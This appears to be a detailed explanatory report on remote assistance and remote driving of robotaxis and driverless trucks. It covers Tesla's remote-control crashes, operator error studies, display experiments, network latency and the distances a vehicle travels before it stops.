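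Even the 7.5% is optimistic, because the agent sees the street through the car's own cameras, and a scene that confuses the software may well confuse the person too. Agents could be right on 98% of all requests but much less often on the hard ones. If they were right 90% of the time in situations like this one, there would still be about a 31% chance that the signals were active after a single "No". A company that wants to rely on an accuracy figure should measure it on the questions its software could not resolve.

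The example also shows why a car is least able to reject a wrong answer when it most needs help. If the car were 99% sure that the signals were active, a "No" from an agent who is right 98% of the time would lower that probability only to 67%, and a car that took its own evidence into account would stay where it was. If the car began at 50%, the same answer would lower the probability to 2%, and the car would go. Software that simply replaces its own estimate with the agent's answer has no protection against a wrong answer in either case. Waymo has not said publicly which method its cars use.

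A second opinion takes time and staff, and a car waiting for one may be blocking a live lane. Companies might fairly object to double-checking every answer for these reasons, but the objection has little force when an answer would release a car from a legally required stop and contradicts the interpretation the car's software rates as more likely. One agent is enough when a wrong answer would cause only a short delay.

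### How long an instruction lasts

The Santa Monica collision also shows remote advice in a more favourable light. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact, and the injured girl walked to the kerb. A remote agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police arrived. In the Cruise crash, by contrast, the car pulled over by itself with a woman underneath it.

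The NTSB does not explain how the agent checked that the car could move safely, or how long the agent waited. Waymo's general policy is less cautious than this sequence suggests. According to its letter, Waymo designed its software to pull over after detecting a collision, even if no operator has confirmed it. Following Koopman's advice to wait until the position of every vulnerable person is known would require a stricter rule.

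Directions such as "move to the kerb" remain valid only while the scene stays as it was when the person gave them. A vehicle can also err by abandoning an instruction too soon. On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed a recall concerning intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November. The article does not say what the officer had signalled or how the car reacted to the obstruction, nor does it mention remote staff.

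When an officer tells a human driver to stop, the driver stays stopped even if a truck then blocks the officer from view. Software that responds only to what its cameras currently show would stop following the instruction once the officer was out of sight. The software needs to store the order and who gave it, and follow it until the officer withdraws it or someone with the authority to do so takes over.

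Permission to go should expire sooner than an order to stop. If an officer waves a car through and then disappears behind a truck, the officer may signal it to stop while hidden, so a car that has not yet entered the intersection should wait until it can see the officer again. The same applies when a remote agent answers "No" to a car asking whether a school bus is signalling it to stop. Even a correct answer describes the signals only when the camera recorded them, and the bus driver can switch them on a second later. The car has to keep watching the bus and treat any new sign of flashing lights or an extended stop arm as cancelling the permission.

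## Driving a stuck vehicle from a distance

The main advantage of having a person steer and brake from a distance is that they can change course at any moment, whereas an adviser who sends an instruction may be unable to correct it once the vehicle has acted on it. The drawback is that the automated driving system no longer plans the movement, so the checks that could have caught an adviser's bad suggestion may be gone.

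How much protection is left depends on the design. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, describe three forms of remote driving. In direct control, the operator's steering and speed commands go straight to the vehicle. In shared control, the vehicle checks each command against safety objectives, such as avoiding a collision, and substitutes a safe command for any that fails. In trajectory guidance, the operator draws a path and the vehicle steers itself along it. Brecht and colleagues classify trajectory guidance as driving, but Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, list it under assistance, so two companies could describe the same function differently.

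The operator can brake as long as the connection holds. The vehicle may also stop itself, either because its collision avoidance is still running or because it has lost the connection. Anyone on board may have a pedal or a stop button.

Tesla's letter to Senator Markey lists several conditions for remote driving besides the standing start and the 10 mph limit. The car restricts acceleration, and before accepting commands it checks the quality of the connection and the health of its own systems. None of these safeguards would detect an object in the car's path. Tesla presents the list as examples, so collision avoidance may also be active, but the company does not say so. It also does not describe what the car does if the connection fails during a remote drive.

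### Five crashes under remote control

Tesla has reported five crashes to NHTSA in which a remote operator had taken control of a robotaxi. The first two became public only in May 2026, when Tesla released the narratives of all 17 of its crash reports. Until then, Tesla had been the only operator of automated vehicles to redact every narrative in full, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. The table combines details from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

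| Date and place | Object hit | Speed | People aboard | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence | 8 mph | Safety monitor, no passengers | Not stated |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | Safety monitor, no passengers | Not stated |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph | Not stated | None |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | About 0.4 mph | No passengers | None; property damage only |
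| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster | About 1 mph | No passengers | None; property damage only |

In July 2025, a car's software failed to move it forward, and the safety monitor requested support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove over the kerb into a fence. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove the car into a barricade.

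The Houston car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. Tesla wrote in its filing, as quoted by Electrek, that the car entered a grassy slope while "the ADS was being supported remotely", and that the operator hit a hidden stump while continuing to recover the car. Tesla calls this person a "remote assistance operator" but listed the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)". It is unclear from this wording whether the operator steered the car onto the slope or only advised it to go there.

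Both August crashes happened in tight gaps. The Dallas car was between a concrete mixer truck and the SUV it touched, and the Austin car was passing between a utility pole and the dumpster.

The monitors' presence did not prevent the first two crashes, although TechSpot reports that the monitors in Tesla's Austin cars had a kill switch. The switch is of little use to a monitor who doesn't know what the remote driver is about to do, and a car moving at 8 mph covers more than three metres in a second. It is unclear from the accounts whether either monitor tried to stop the car.

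### No failure rate follows

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes, so the data omit remote drives that end without one. This is why, as Electrek points out, every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision. Tesla does not disclose how many remote drives there have been, so the failure rate is unknown. Five crashes would mean a rate of 10% if there were 50 drives, but 0.1% if there were 5,000.

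The filings support a rougher comparison. Tesla had filed 36 crash reports by September 2026, according to UA.News, so remote driving accounted for about 14% of them. Tesla describes remote driving as a rare last resort at no more than 10 mph, so it is very unlikely to make up 14% of the fleet's mileage. If that description is accurate, Tesla's robotaxis have had more reported crashes per mile under remote drivers than under their own software.

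This does not show that the operators are worse drivers than the software, because they took over only after the software had failed to get the car out of a tight or confusing place, where each metre is harder to drive than on an open street. A fair test would compare remote driving with other ways of recovering equally stuck cars, such as sending an employee to drive them out.

The known damage is slight, as expected at these speeds. The three most recent crashes all happened at 2 mph or less, where a car has at most about a twentieth of the kinetic energy it has at 9 mph. The lower speeds might reflect more careful practice, but three crashes are too few to tell. Low speed gives little protection, however, to someone who is already under the car. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 never exceeded 7.7 mph during the dragging, which is within Tesla's limit for remote driving.

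### The dispute between advising and driving

Tesla defends remote driving as a way to get cars out of bad positions quickly, but none of the five crash accounts describes a car exposed to fast traffic. The dead end in Houston is the kind of place where waiting does the least harm. In the first two Austin crashes, a safety monitor was already in the car, and Engadget reports that the monitor was behind the wheel. If that is right, the monitor could presumably have driven the car out.

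The crashes suggest that Tesla's operators also use remote driving for routine recoveries, where the argument about exposed cars does not apply. But the accounts are short, the Dallas car may have been blocking the street, and crash data would not include successful rescues from dangerous roads.

Waymo told Senator Markey that it has never used remote driving, because remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than advice is. Its one near-exception is the 2 mph, fixed-steering tool for high-speed roads, which as of February 2026 it had used only in training. A high-speed road is nearly the opposite of the residential dead end in Houston, although Electrek writes that this exception describes "almost exactly the Houston scenario". Waymo has prepared for the situation in which Tesla's argument is strongest, but gives its staff much less freedom to steer than Tesla does.

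Driving at the lower speed adds little time. A car takes 30 seconds to cover 27 metres at 2 mph and six seconds at 10 mph. The extra 24 seconds matter on a fast road, but an operator may need longer than that just to connect and understand the scene. The slower car also has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy if it hits something. Fixed steering angles prevent a sudden wrong turn of the wheel, but they also stop the operator from steering around an obstacle, so the path has to be clear before the car starts.

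Aurora also rules out remote driving for security reasons. Its trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder could not drive them from a distance. An intruder might still send a truck false advice, but the truck could reject it. Tesla makes intrusion harder by encrypting its connection and requiring operators to identify themselves with a hardware device.

Hans and Walter argue for remote driving over remote assistance, using the example of a driverless truck that travels between two depots, mostly by highway. A remote assistant can help only after the truck has stopped, and a stop at road works or a crash scene may itself disrupt traffic. A remote driver could take over before the truck reaches a difficult stretch and drive it for miles where lane markings are missing. In their view, a remote assistant's advice at best restores the automated system to its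 normal performance, while a remote driver adds abilities that the system lacks. They suspect that robotaxi companies chose remote assistance largely because it is easier to build into an existing system.

Hans works for Vay, a Berlin company that develops remote driving, and the paper relies on a model of road conditions and tests neither method. It acknowledges that assistance copes better with a weak network and suits decisions such as choosing a new route. The argument for remote driving is persuasive for a truck facing several miles of road works, but much weaker for a robotaxi that needs to move a few metres. An operator who takes over a moving truck also loses the time to think that a stop provides.

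### How often remote drivers make mistakes

Vay has published the kind of figures that Tesla withholds, but they cover ordinary driving, not rescues. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) analysed the work of 25 remote drivers on public streets in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. All had held a driving licence for at least two years and completed Vay's training programme. They drove only in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph.

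Each car carried a safety driver who could take over by moving the steering wheel or pressing a pedal. The remote drivers announced what they intended to do, and the safety driver took over if a remote driver did something else, broke a traffic rule or created a potentially unsafe situation. Hans and Adamy used video recordings to classify the reasons for each intervention. They left out interventions caused by technical failures or other road users' mistakes.

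In 14,292 km of driving, the safety drivers intervened 183 times because of a remote driver's error, or about once every 78 km. Of these interventions, 38% involved a late response to other road users or obstacles. In 22%, the car left its lane, mostly to the left, and 19% involved late braking for signs or traffic lights. In another 8%, a light turned red as the car approached.

The car was moving at less than 6 mph in 61% of the errors involving other road users or obstacles, and in 44% of the lane departures. Operators can therefore still make many errors under a 10 mph limit, which makes a collision less severe but doesn't ensure that the operator steers correctly. These figures don't prove that slow driving is riskier, because cars go slowly where driving is difficult, such as at junctions and in turns.

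Drivers with less than 200 km of remote experience braked late in 27 cases. In 25 of them, the driver had seen the sign or light and said so aloud, but had not braked adequately. Besides noticing the hazard, the driver needed a sense of how the distant car would respond. Hans and Adamy suggest that the missing physical feel of the car may be part of the cause, even though Vay's steering wheel gives some force feedback.

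Drivers made far fewer errors with practice. Errors involving other road users or obstacles occurred about once every 84 km among drivers with less than 200 km of experience, and about once every 930 km among those with 500 to 800 km. Lane departures during slow turns fell from one every 197 km in the first group to one every 5,080 km among all drivers with more than 200 km. Most of the overall improvement came within the first 400 km. Average speed rose from 11 to 14 mph over the same range of experience, so the drivers did not reduce their errors by slowing down.

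Some of this improvement may be an artefact. Only 18 of the 25 drivers contributed data beyond 200 km, and 16 beyond 500 km. If the weaker drivers left early, the average would have improved even if nobody learned anything. Safety drivers may also have waited longer before correcting someone they had come to trust. Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they cannot tell how many of the 183 errors would have led to real danger without intervention.

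The learning curve is a problem for companies that use remote driving only as a last resort. If a typical rescue covered 50 metres, an operator would need 8,000 rescues to accumulate 400 km. Operators therefore have to gain their experience by driving remotely as a routine part of training. Tesla says its operators receive classroom and behind-the-wheel training and then practise on simulated cases, but does not say how far they drive remotely before they start work.

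The rate of one intervention every 78 km probably understates the risk of a rescue. It would mean about one error in 1,560 rescues of 50 metres, but the 78 km include long stretches of easy street, whereas a rescue consists almost entirely of the slow, awkward movements in which Vay's trainees made many of their mistakes.

### Checking the path ahead

Engineers can limit what a remote driver is able to do wrong by requiring a clear path. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a method called the *free corridor*. The stretch in front of the vehicle must stay free of obstacles, so that the vehicle has room to brake if it loses the connection. The length of the corridor depends on the speed v, the time t that the vehicle takes to detect the loss, and the deceleration a:

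length = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

If the vehicle takes half a second to detect a lost connection and then brakes moderately, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 0.6 metres to stop from 2 mph, 5.6 metres from 10 mph and 49 metres from 35 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a speed limit shortens the path that has to be clear as well as softening any impact. The shorter path makes it possible to check that the way is clear in a crowded street. Another method that Brettin and colleagues review adjusts the permitted speed to the quality of the network, and allows for curves and the distance to the vehicle in front.

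A corridor's safety depends on the sensors that check it, and they might have missed the Houston stump, which Tesla describes as hidden. People can also step into a corridor after the vehicle has checked it.

Narrow gaps are a further difficulty. Vay's operators see a one-metre margin drawn on each side of the planned path as a visual aid. If the cars in Dallas and in the Austin alley had enforced such a margin, their operators might never have been able to move them. A car may be stuck because the gap is narrow, so a rule that prevents all contact can also stop an operator from freeing it. In a narrow gap, the sensible choices are to drive much more slowly with a smaller margin or to have a person on the spot move the car.

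### Letting the vehicle refuse a command

Shared control goes further than a speed limit because the vehicle can override the operator. A car's sensors should normally detect objects as large as a fence or a construction barricade, so working collision avoidance should have prevented the first two Tesla crashes or at least slowed the cars. The published accounts do not show whether Tesla's collision avoidance was off during these remote drives, whether it failed, or whether the operators could overrule it.

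Brecht and colleagues asked eight specialists from research and industry to compare shared control with five other methods. The specialists met at the Technical University of Munich and watched simulations of five situations in which an automated car gets stuck. After each one, they had 20 minutes to score the methods from one to five on five criteria: time needed, risk from an operator's mistake, robustness to network problems, controllability and mental demand. Controllability meant how well the operator could judge a critical situation and respond suitably. They also ranked the methods for each situation. The table gives some of the results, with 1 as the best rank.

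| Method | What the operator does | Risk from operator's mistake | Controllability | False obstacle | Left turn through busy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers and sets the speed | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Shared control | Steers, but the vehicle can override | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Trajectory guidance | Draws a path for the vehicle to follow | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Waypoint guidance | Sets points; the vehicle checks them and plans | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
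| Collaborative planning | Chooses a path that the vehicle suggests | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Perception modification | Corrects the vehicle's picture of the scene | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Direct control ranked last on four of the five criteria. It ranked first on controllability, because operators are used to steering and can change their minds while the car is moving. The specialists preferred some form of advice in three situations: a false obstacle, a badly parked car at a junction, and a double-parked car that the vehicle could pass only by crossing a solid line. They clearly preferred remote driving for the left turn, where the gaps in traffic keep changing. At a construction site, they rated the two approaches about equally, with shared control first.

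Shared control also ranked first overall, with collaborative planning and perception modification tied for second. The specialists thought it would work in the widest range of situations, though it did not come first on any single criterion. Brecht and colleagues recommend offering all three, with shared control for cases that advice cannot resolve.

These results are the opinions of eight specialists, and no one drove a car to test the methods. The specialists assumed that direct control and trajectory guidance had no collision avoidance, so part of shared control's advantage came from that assumption. Three of them worked for or had founded companies that provide remote operation. Brecht and colleagues cite some experimental support, from two earlier studies in which shared control led to fewer collisions than direct control. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a later comparison of ways to guide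 a vehicle through road works, left out direct remote driving, so it cannot settle the question.

Shared control ranked last for the false obstacle, where the car's collision avoidance can conflict with the operator's commands. The car has stopped because it detects something that isn't there, and its collision avoidance may block the command to drive on for the same reason. Brecht and colleagues want operators to be able to correct or overrule the car's perception while driving. But if the obstacle is real, this removes the car's protection against hitting it. A safer design would let the operator dismiss one object, keep collision avoidance active for everything else, and hold the car to walking pace until it had passed the spot.

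### When the connection fails

None of these limits ensures a safe stop if the connection fails. Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain. A remote driver takes over, but the connection drops halfway through the site. The driver can no longer control the car, and the automated system was not designed to handle the site. The car might hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

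Backup networks reduce the risk of losing the connection but cannot remove it, because the car depends on mobile phone masts that its manufacturer does not control. Braking in a straight line is also a poor general solution. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers varied how hard a remotely driven car braked on an urban road and how quickly the driver behind reacted. Straight-line braking was unsafe under their assumptions. A British guideline quoted by Brettin and colleagues, BSI Flex 1886, calls stopping in a straight line "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". It requires the vehicle to have enough self-driving ability to stop safely when the connection fails. Germany's remote-driving regulation also requires an automatic manoeuvre for this, but does not specify in detail how it must work.

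Brettin and colleagues propose that companies allow remote driving only where the vehicle can reach an adequate stop by itself, even if network coverage is good. A vehicle that needs a remote driver may still meet this condition, because stopping safely is easier than driving on. For example, a car may be unable to work out which of two conflicting sets of lane markings applies but still detect people, cones and following traffic well enough to choose a place to stop. The researchers suggest a separate onboard system designed only for stopping safely.

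The proposal is a concept, illustrated with an example but not tested on the road. It would rule out some of the rescues for which remote driving is most attractive. Brecht and colleagues favour remote driving when the scene changes quickly, the operator has to negotiate with other road users, or the car has a long way to go. In all of these cases, stopping safely may be hard if the car suddenly loses its remote driver. A short move to the shoulder at 2 mph is easier to permit, because the car can stop within a metre. Even then, it could stop with its rear still in the traffic lane, so the operator needs to check that the connection is stable before starting.

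## What a remote operator can see, and how late

Before answering a query from a stopped car or moving it, a remote operator has to work out what is happening around it. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides this *situation awareness* into three levels: perceiving what is in a scene, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. She developed the model with military pilots, who are at the scene and follow events as they unfold. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) point out in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that a remote operator instead "drops in" and has to build all three levels from nothing.

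### Three levels of awareness through a camera

A remote operator's perception suffers first, because the operator sees only what the cameras cover and can easily overlook something that only one of them shows. In the Cruise crash, a side camera showed the trapped woman's feet and lower legs, so an operator who watched only the front view could have missed her.

Depth is hard to judge on a flat screen. When people move, near objects shift across their view more than distant ones do, and the brain uses the difference to estimate distance. Mutzenich and colleagues note that a forward camera view weakens this cue. A car that is standing still doesn't produce the cue, so the operator has to judge whether a gap is wide enough without it.

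Drivers also learn a lot by feel. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, say that drivers feel the road's slope and the vehicle's speed, and recommend that tests of remote drivers ask about both. A person in the driver's seat might also feel a wheel press against something out of sight, such as the tree stump that a Tesla operator hit in Houston. Sound may be missing too, or may be poor and have to compete with the noise of the control room. An operator who hears a siren but cannot tell which direction it is coming from can make only limited use of it.

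A remote operator does have some advantages over a driver in the seat, because laser sensors measure distances directly and a car with cameras on every side provides a wider view.

Video may not give a remote operator enough context to understand a scene. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a crowd blocking the road. A human driver might edge forward slowly, but would know not to if the people were standing around a casualty. On a screen, a crowd seen from behind may look the same in either case. Understanding traffic also takes longer than seeing it. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, which Mutzenich and colleagues cite, people who watched videos of a three-lane road needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the layout of the traffic, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own.

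Joining late impairs the operator's projection most. If a child runs behind a parked van ten seconds before the car requests help, someone who saw this expects the child to come out again, but the operator sees only a van. A short replay of the moments before the request would help but would take time. None of the seven companies mentions such a replay in its letter to Senator Markey.

Remote operators understand a stalled vehicle's situation much faster when they know why it stopped. Mutzenich and colleagues cite field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain, in which operators needed about 29 seconds if the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, but 162 seconds on average if it could not specify the problem. Part of the gap may exist because a vehicle that cannot diagnose its problem may well be in a more confusing place. Even so, Koopman's estimate of 45 seconds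 to a minute for a chaotic scene looks optimistic for a car that requests help without giving a reason.

### What viewers miss and what they invent

*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) examined what people take in from a driving video. The researchers recruited ten licensed drivers online and showed each of them eight clips of British roads, from motorways to residential streets. After each clip, the drivers described aloud what was happening and what would happen next. The researchers removed the sound, partly because a trial run suggested that road noise gave viewers clues about speed.

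The amount viewers reported varied widely, with one reporting 90% less than another. Some did not mention an abandoned refuse truck at the side of a country road, but they may have seen it and not thought it worth mentioning, so the study cannot separate poor awareness from brevity. Either would leave gaps in a remote operator's description of the scene to a colleague or the police.

Other mistakes are harder to explain away. One viewer reported a second roundabout that was not in the clip, and another said a car had flashed its lights when it had not. A third described indicating before passing a parked vehicle, which the video could not have shown. The researchers attribute this last report to expectation, because drivers are supposed to indicate at that point. Some viewers also misjudged the car's speed. One believed it was doing much more than 30 mph, although the researchers had kept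 to the speed limits while filming.

Two invented details in 80 viewings is a low rate, and the viewers were untrained people watching a small window on their own computers. But an invented detail is worse than a missing one, because an operator who falsely remembers that the lane was clear has no reason to look again. Operators should therefore check the decisive detail on the screen just before giving an answer that will set a car in motion.

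### Where a richer display helps and where it does not

Adding cameras may not help, because extra views compete for the operator's attention. Each of the ten viewers saw half the clips with a rear view in the corner of the screen, and it had no clear effect on their descriptions. One viewer liked it, while another did not recognize it at first and ignored it. In later experiments for a doctoral thesis, Mutzenich (2022) found that people had worse situation awareness with the rear view than without it.

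Stalled cars still need a rear camera. The viewers in the first study were watching a car drive forwards, when the rear view matters least, but an operator about to back a car out of a blocked street needs that view more than any other. A good display would enlarge the rear view at that moment and keep it small otherwise.

Operators also perform worse when one workstation combines several jobs. *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes an experiment in which 16 people used a setup for both monitoring vehicles and driving them remotely. The researchers estimated that combining the tasks increased missed alerts and reaction times by about a quarter each. They then tested a screen layout designed only for monitoring with 24 people.

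A well-chosen cue can help a remote operator more than another video feed. In *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell gave operators a timer for each stationary vehicle and a visual alert ten seconds after it stopped. They report that the alert reduced unnecessary interventions. A plausible reason is that the timer gives an operator who is new to the scene a little of the history they lack. It helps them distinguish a car that has stood for four seconds, and is probably waiting for something, from one that has stood for four minutes and is probably stuck.

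In the most realistic recent test of displays, *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), 18 people, mostly university students, remotely drove a real, car-sized electric vehicle. The course, marked out in a car park, was about 40 metres long and 10 metres wide. The drivers had to park, make a tight turn, steer through a chicane and stop at a line.

Everyone drove the course three times, using a different display each time, in a balanced order. One display showed video from the front and side cameras. Another showed only the laser sensor's measurements, as a cloud of coloured dots seen from above and behind the vehicle. The third combined the front camera with a bird's-eye view of the dots, from directly overhead. The table gives the averages.

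| Measure | Cameras only | Laser only | Front camera and bird's-eye view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 (higher is better) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Workload, out of 100 (lower is better) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Time per lap | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |

Drivers rated the combined display more usable than either the laser-only display or cameras alone, and both differences were statistically significant. They also had a lower workload and faster laps with the combined display than with the laser-only one. Compared with cameras alone, workload was lower and laps were five seconds faster, but neither difference was significant. Kuczma and colleagues write that the combined view "maximizes safety margins", but the number of collisions did not differ significantly between any of the displays,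 and the average was slightly lower with cameras alone.

The stopping distances may reflect a real benefit, because a flat picture makes it hard to judge where the front of the vehicle ends. But among the driving measures, the researchers report a significant difference only in lap time. They also removed about 7% of the measurements as outliers, which is a concern in a safety test because the most extreme runs may matter most.

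Whichever display they used, drivers hit something more than once per lap, at what must have been about walking pace or less. Most had little or no experience of remote driving, so the result fits the steep learning curve that Vay found among its drivers.

The test was easier than a rescue in that the drivers could take as long as they wanted to get to know the vehicle and the course, and nothing on the course moved. An operator who joins a stalled car has neither advantage. The bird's-eye view could hide low obstacles, such as a kerb or a stump, because the researchers simplified the picture by filtering out the ground with a height threshold of 20 cm.

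Kuczma and colleagues set out to challenge an earlier study by Boker and Lanir, which found that a bird's-eye view sometimes made important features harder to notice. The 150 participants in the earlier study watched but did not drive. The two results are compatible, since a view from above may help someone place a vehicle between two cones and still make it harder to recognize that a shape beside the road is a child. An operator steering through a gap may therefore need a different display from one identifying an obstacle.

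### How old the picture is

A remote operator sees events at the vehicle after a delay, and the operator's commands also take effect after a delay. Either delay is called *latency*. The table shows the one-way latency that companies reported to Senator Edward J. Markey, in milliseconds (ms), or thousandths of a second. Some figures come from the companies' letters and others from later correspondence with his office.

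| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not stated | Not stated |

Motional's two figures probably differ because video contains far more data than a short instruction. Tesla's silence is the most important gap, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive cars remotely.

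The figures are not strictly comparable. In its letter, Waymo gives only medians, so half of its transmissions take longer, by an unstated amount. It also defines latency as transmission time alone, which excludes the time the camera needs to record an image and the time the software at both ends needs to compress and display it. Kuczma and colleagues also did not measure the total delay in their car park, where the video link added at most 25 ms.

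Senator Markey's office criticizes Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, whose connection delay is two-thirds longer than that of its US staff. Waymo replies that the network route matters much more than physical distance, and that its US centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. They can both be right, because distance within the United States may make little difference while the connection to the Philippines takes an extra tenth of a second each way. Whether the extra delay matters depends on what the operator is doing.

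### How far the vehicle travels before it stops

For someone driving remotely, four delays add up before the vehicle comes to rest. The picture has to reach the operator, the operator has to react, the command has to travel back, and the brakes have to do their work. Replacing the detection time in the free-corridor formula with the video delay u, the reaction time r and the command delay d gives the distance, where v is again the speed and a the deceleration:

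distance = v × (u + r + d) + v² ÷ (2a)

The example below uses Motional's delays of 300 ms and 80 ms, a reaction time of one second and moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared. Motional's agents advise vehicles but do not drive them, and the example uses their delays because Tesla has not published its own. The one-second reaction time is also an assumption, and a fairly generous one, because it suits an operator already watching the right part of the screen.

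| Stage | Duration | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 2 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 0.3 s | 1.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Operator reacts | 1.0 s | 4.5 m | 0.9 m |
| Command reaches the vehicle | 0.08 s | 0.4 m | 0.1 m |
| **Total before braking starts** | **1.38 s** | **6.2 m** | **1.2 m** |
| Vehicle brakes | 1.5 s at 10 mph; 0.3 s at 2 mph | 3.3 m | 0.1 m |
| **Total** | | **9.5 m** | **1.4 m** |

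At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, the vehicle travels more than a car's length before it begins to slow down, mostly while the remote driver is reacting. If Waymo's domestic delay replaces Motional's delays in both directions, the vehicle travels 5.8 metres before braking. With Waymo's overseas delay, it travels 6.7 metres. A driver who took two seconds to react instead of one would add 4.5 metres, five times the difference between Waymo's domestic and overseas centres.

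Driving slowly helps a great deal, but in a very narrow gap it does not make up for the delay. The Tesla that touched a parked SUV in Dallas was moving at about 0.4 mph. With the same delays, a car at that speed would travel 25 cm before the brakes came on, which may be more room than the operator had. In a gap like that, the vehicle has to stop itself using its own sensors, because their data doesn't have to cross a network.

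### The 300-millisecond limit

Senator Markey's office compares the companies' figures with a 300 ms threshold, above which it says research suggests remote driving can be dangerous. It takes the number from a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* The paper is about teleoperation, in which a person controls a moving vehicle over a network.

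Even for driving, 300 ms is not a sharp boundary. A vehicle covers 4.7 metres in that time at 35 mph but only 27 cm at 2 mph, so the same delay can be serious on one road and tolerable on another. Mutzenich and colleagues cite T-Systems, a German technology company, for the stricter view that a picture more than 50 ms old is too out of date for useful interaction. Every company that published a typical figure reported a delay longer than 50 ms.

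The office lists the 300 ms limit alongside one-way delays without saying whether the limit covers one direction or both. Remote drivers experience both, because they see the effect of turning the wheel only after the command has gone out and a new picture has come back. Motional's round-trip delay is 380 ms. Waymo's would be about 300 ms from its US centres and 500 ms from overseas, if the delay is the same in each direction.

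The limit does not apply to advising a stopped vehicle. A remote driver constantly makes small corrections, and if the video is delayed, the driver may keep steering after the car has turned far enough and then have to steer back. Someone who tells a stationary car that an object is a plastic bag makes no such corrections, and the car stays still until the answer arrives. The office acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance.

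### When a late answer becomes a wrong one

Delay still matters for a stopped vehicle if the scene changes before the answer arrives. The relevant delay runs from the agent's last look at the decisive detail to the moment the vehicle acts. If the agent studies a still image for five seconds, that image would be about 5.3 seconds old when the answer arrives from one of Waymo's US centres, and about 5.5 seconds old when it arrives from an overseas centre.

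The risk depends on how often something relevant changes. Suppose such changes occur at random, on average once every 30 seconds at a busy crossing and once every ten minutes on a quiet street. If A is the age of the answer and M the average time between changes, then:

chance that the answer is out of date = 1 − e^(−A ÷ M)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an answer from the US centre has a 16% chance of being out of date at the crossing, and an answer from overseas has about a 17% chance. On the quiet street, both chances are below 1%. If the agent thinks for ten seconds longer, the chance at the crossing rises to 40%. For advice, the agent's thinking time and how busy the street is therefore matter far more than which country the agent is in.

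Agents can take more time to look without making their answers older if they watch live video and check the decisive detail again just before answering. They then answer from a picture little more than a second old, which in the example lowers the chance at the crossing to about 4%.

The argument assumes that the vehicle waits, but the Cruise car did not. Waymo has designed its collision alerts to reach an operator in about 100 ms, but even an alert that fast would have come too late for a person to keep the Cruise car still.

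A delay is most dangerous when the operator doesn't notice it. A frozen picture of an empty street looks the same as live video of one. Displaying the picture's age would reveal the delay, and blocking the operator's answers when the picture is too old would prevent the mistake. The vehicle can similarly check the age of the commands it receives. May Mobility says its system doesn't execute expired commands, although it lists this as a defence against intruders and doesn't say how soon a command expires. A sensible limit would be a few seconds beside a busy crossing and could be much longer on an empty road.

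## Passing control to a person and back again

A person who sees the scene clearly can still cause an accident while taking control. The new controls may not match the machine's state, it may be unclear who is in charge, or there may be too little time. Returning control is also risky if the machine resumes before it has up-to-date information about its surroundings. In 2006 an unmanned aircraft with a working engine crashed in Arizona after two handovers went wrong within minutes of each other.

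### A lever with two meanings

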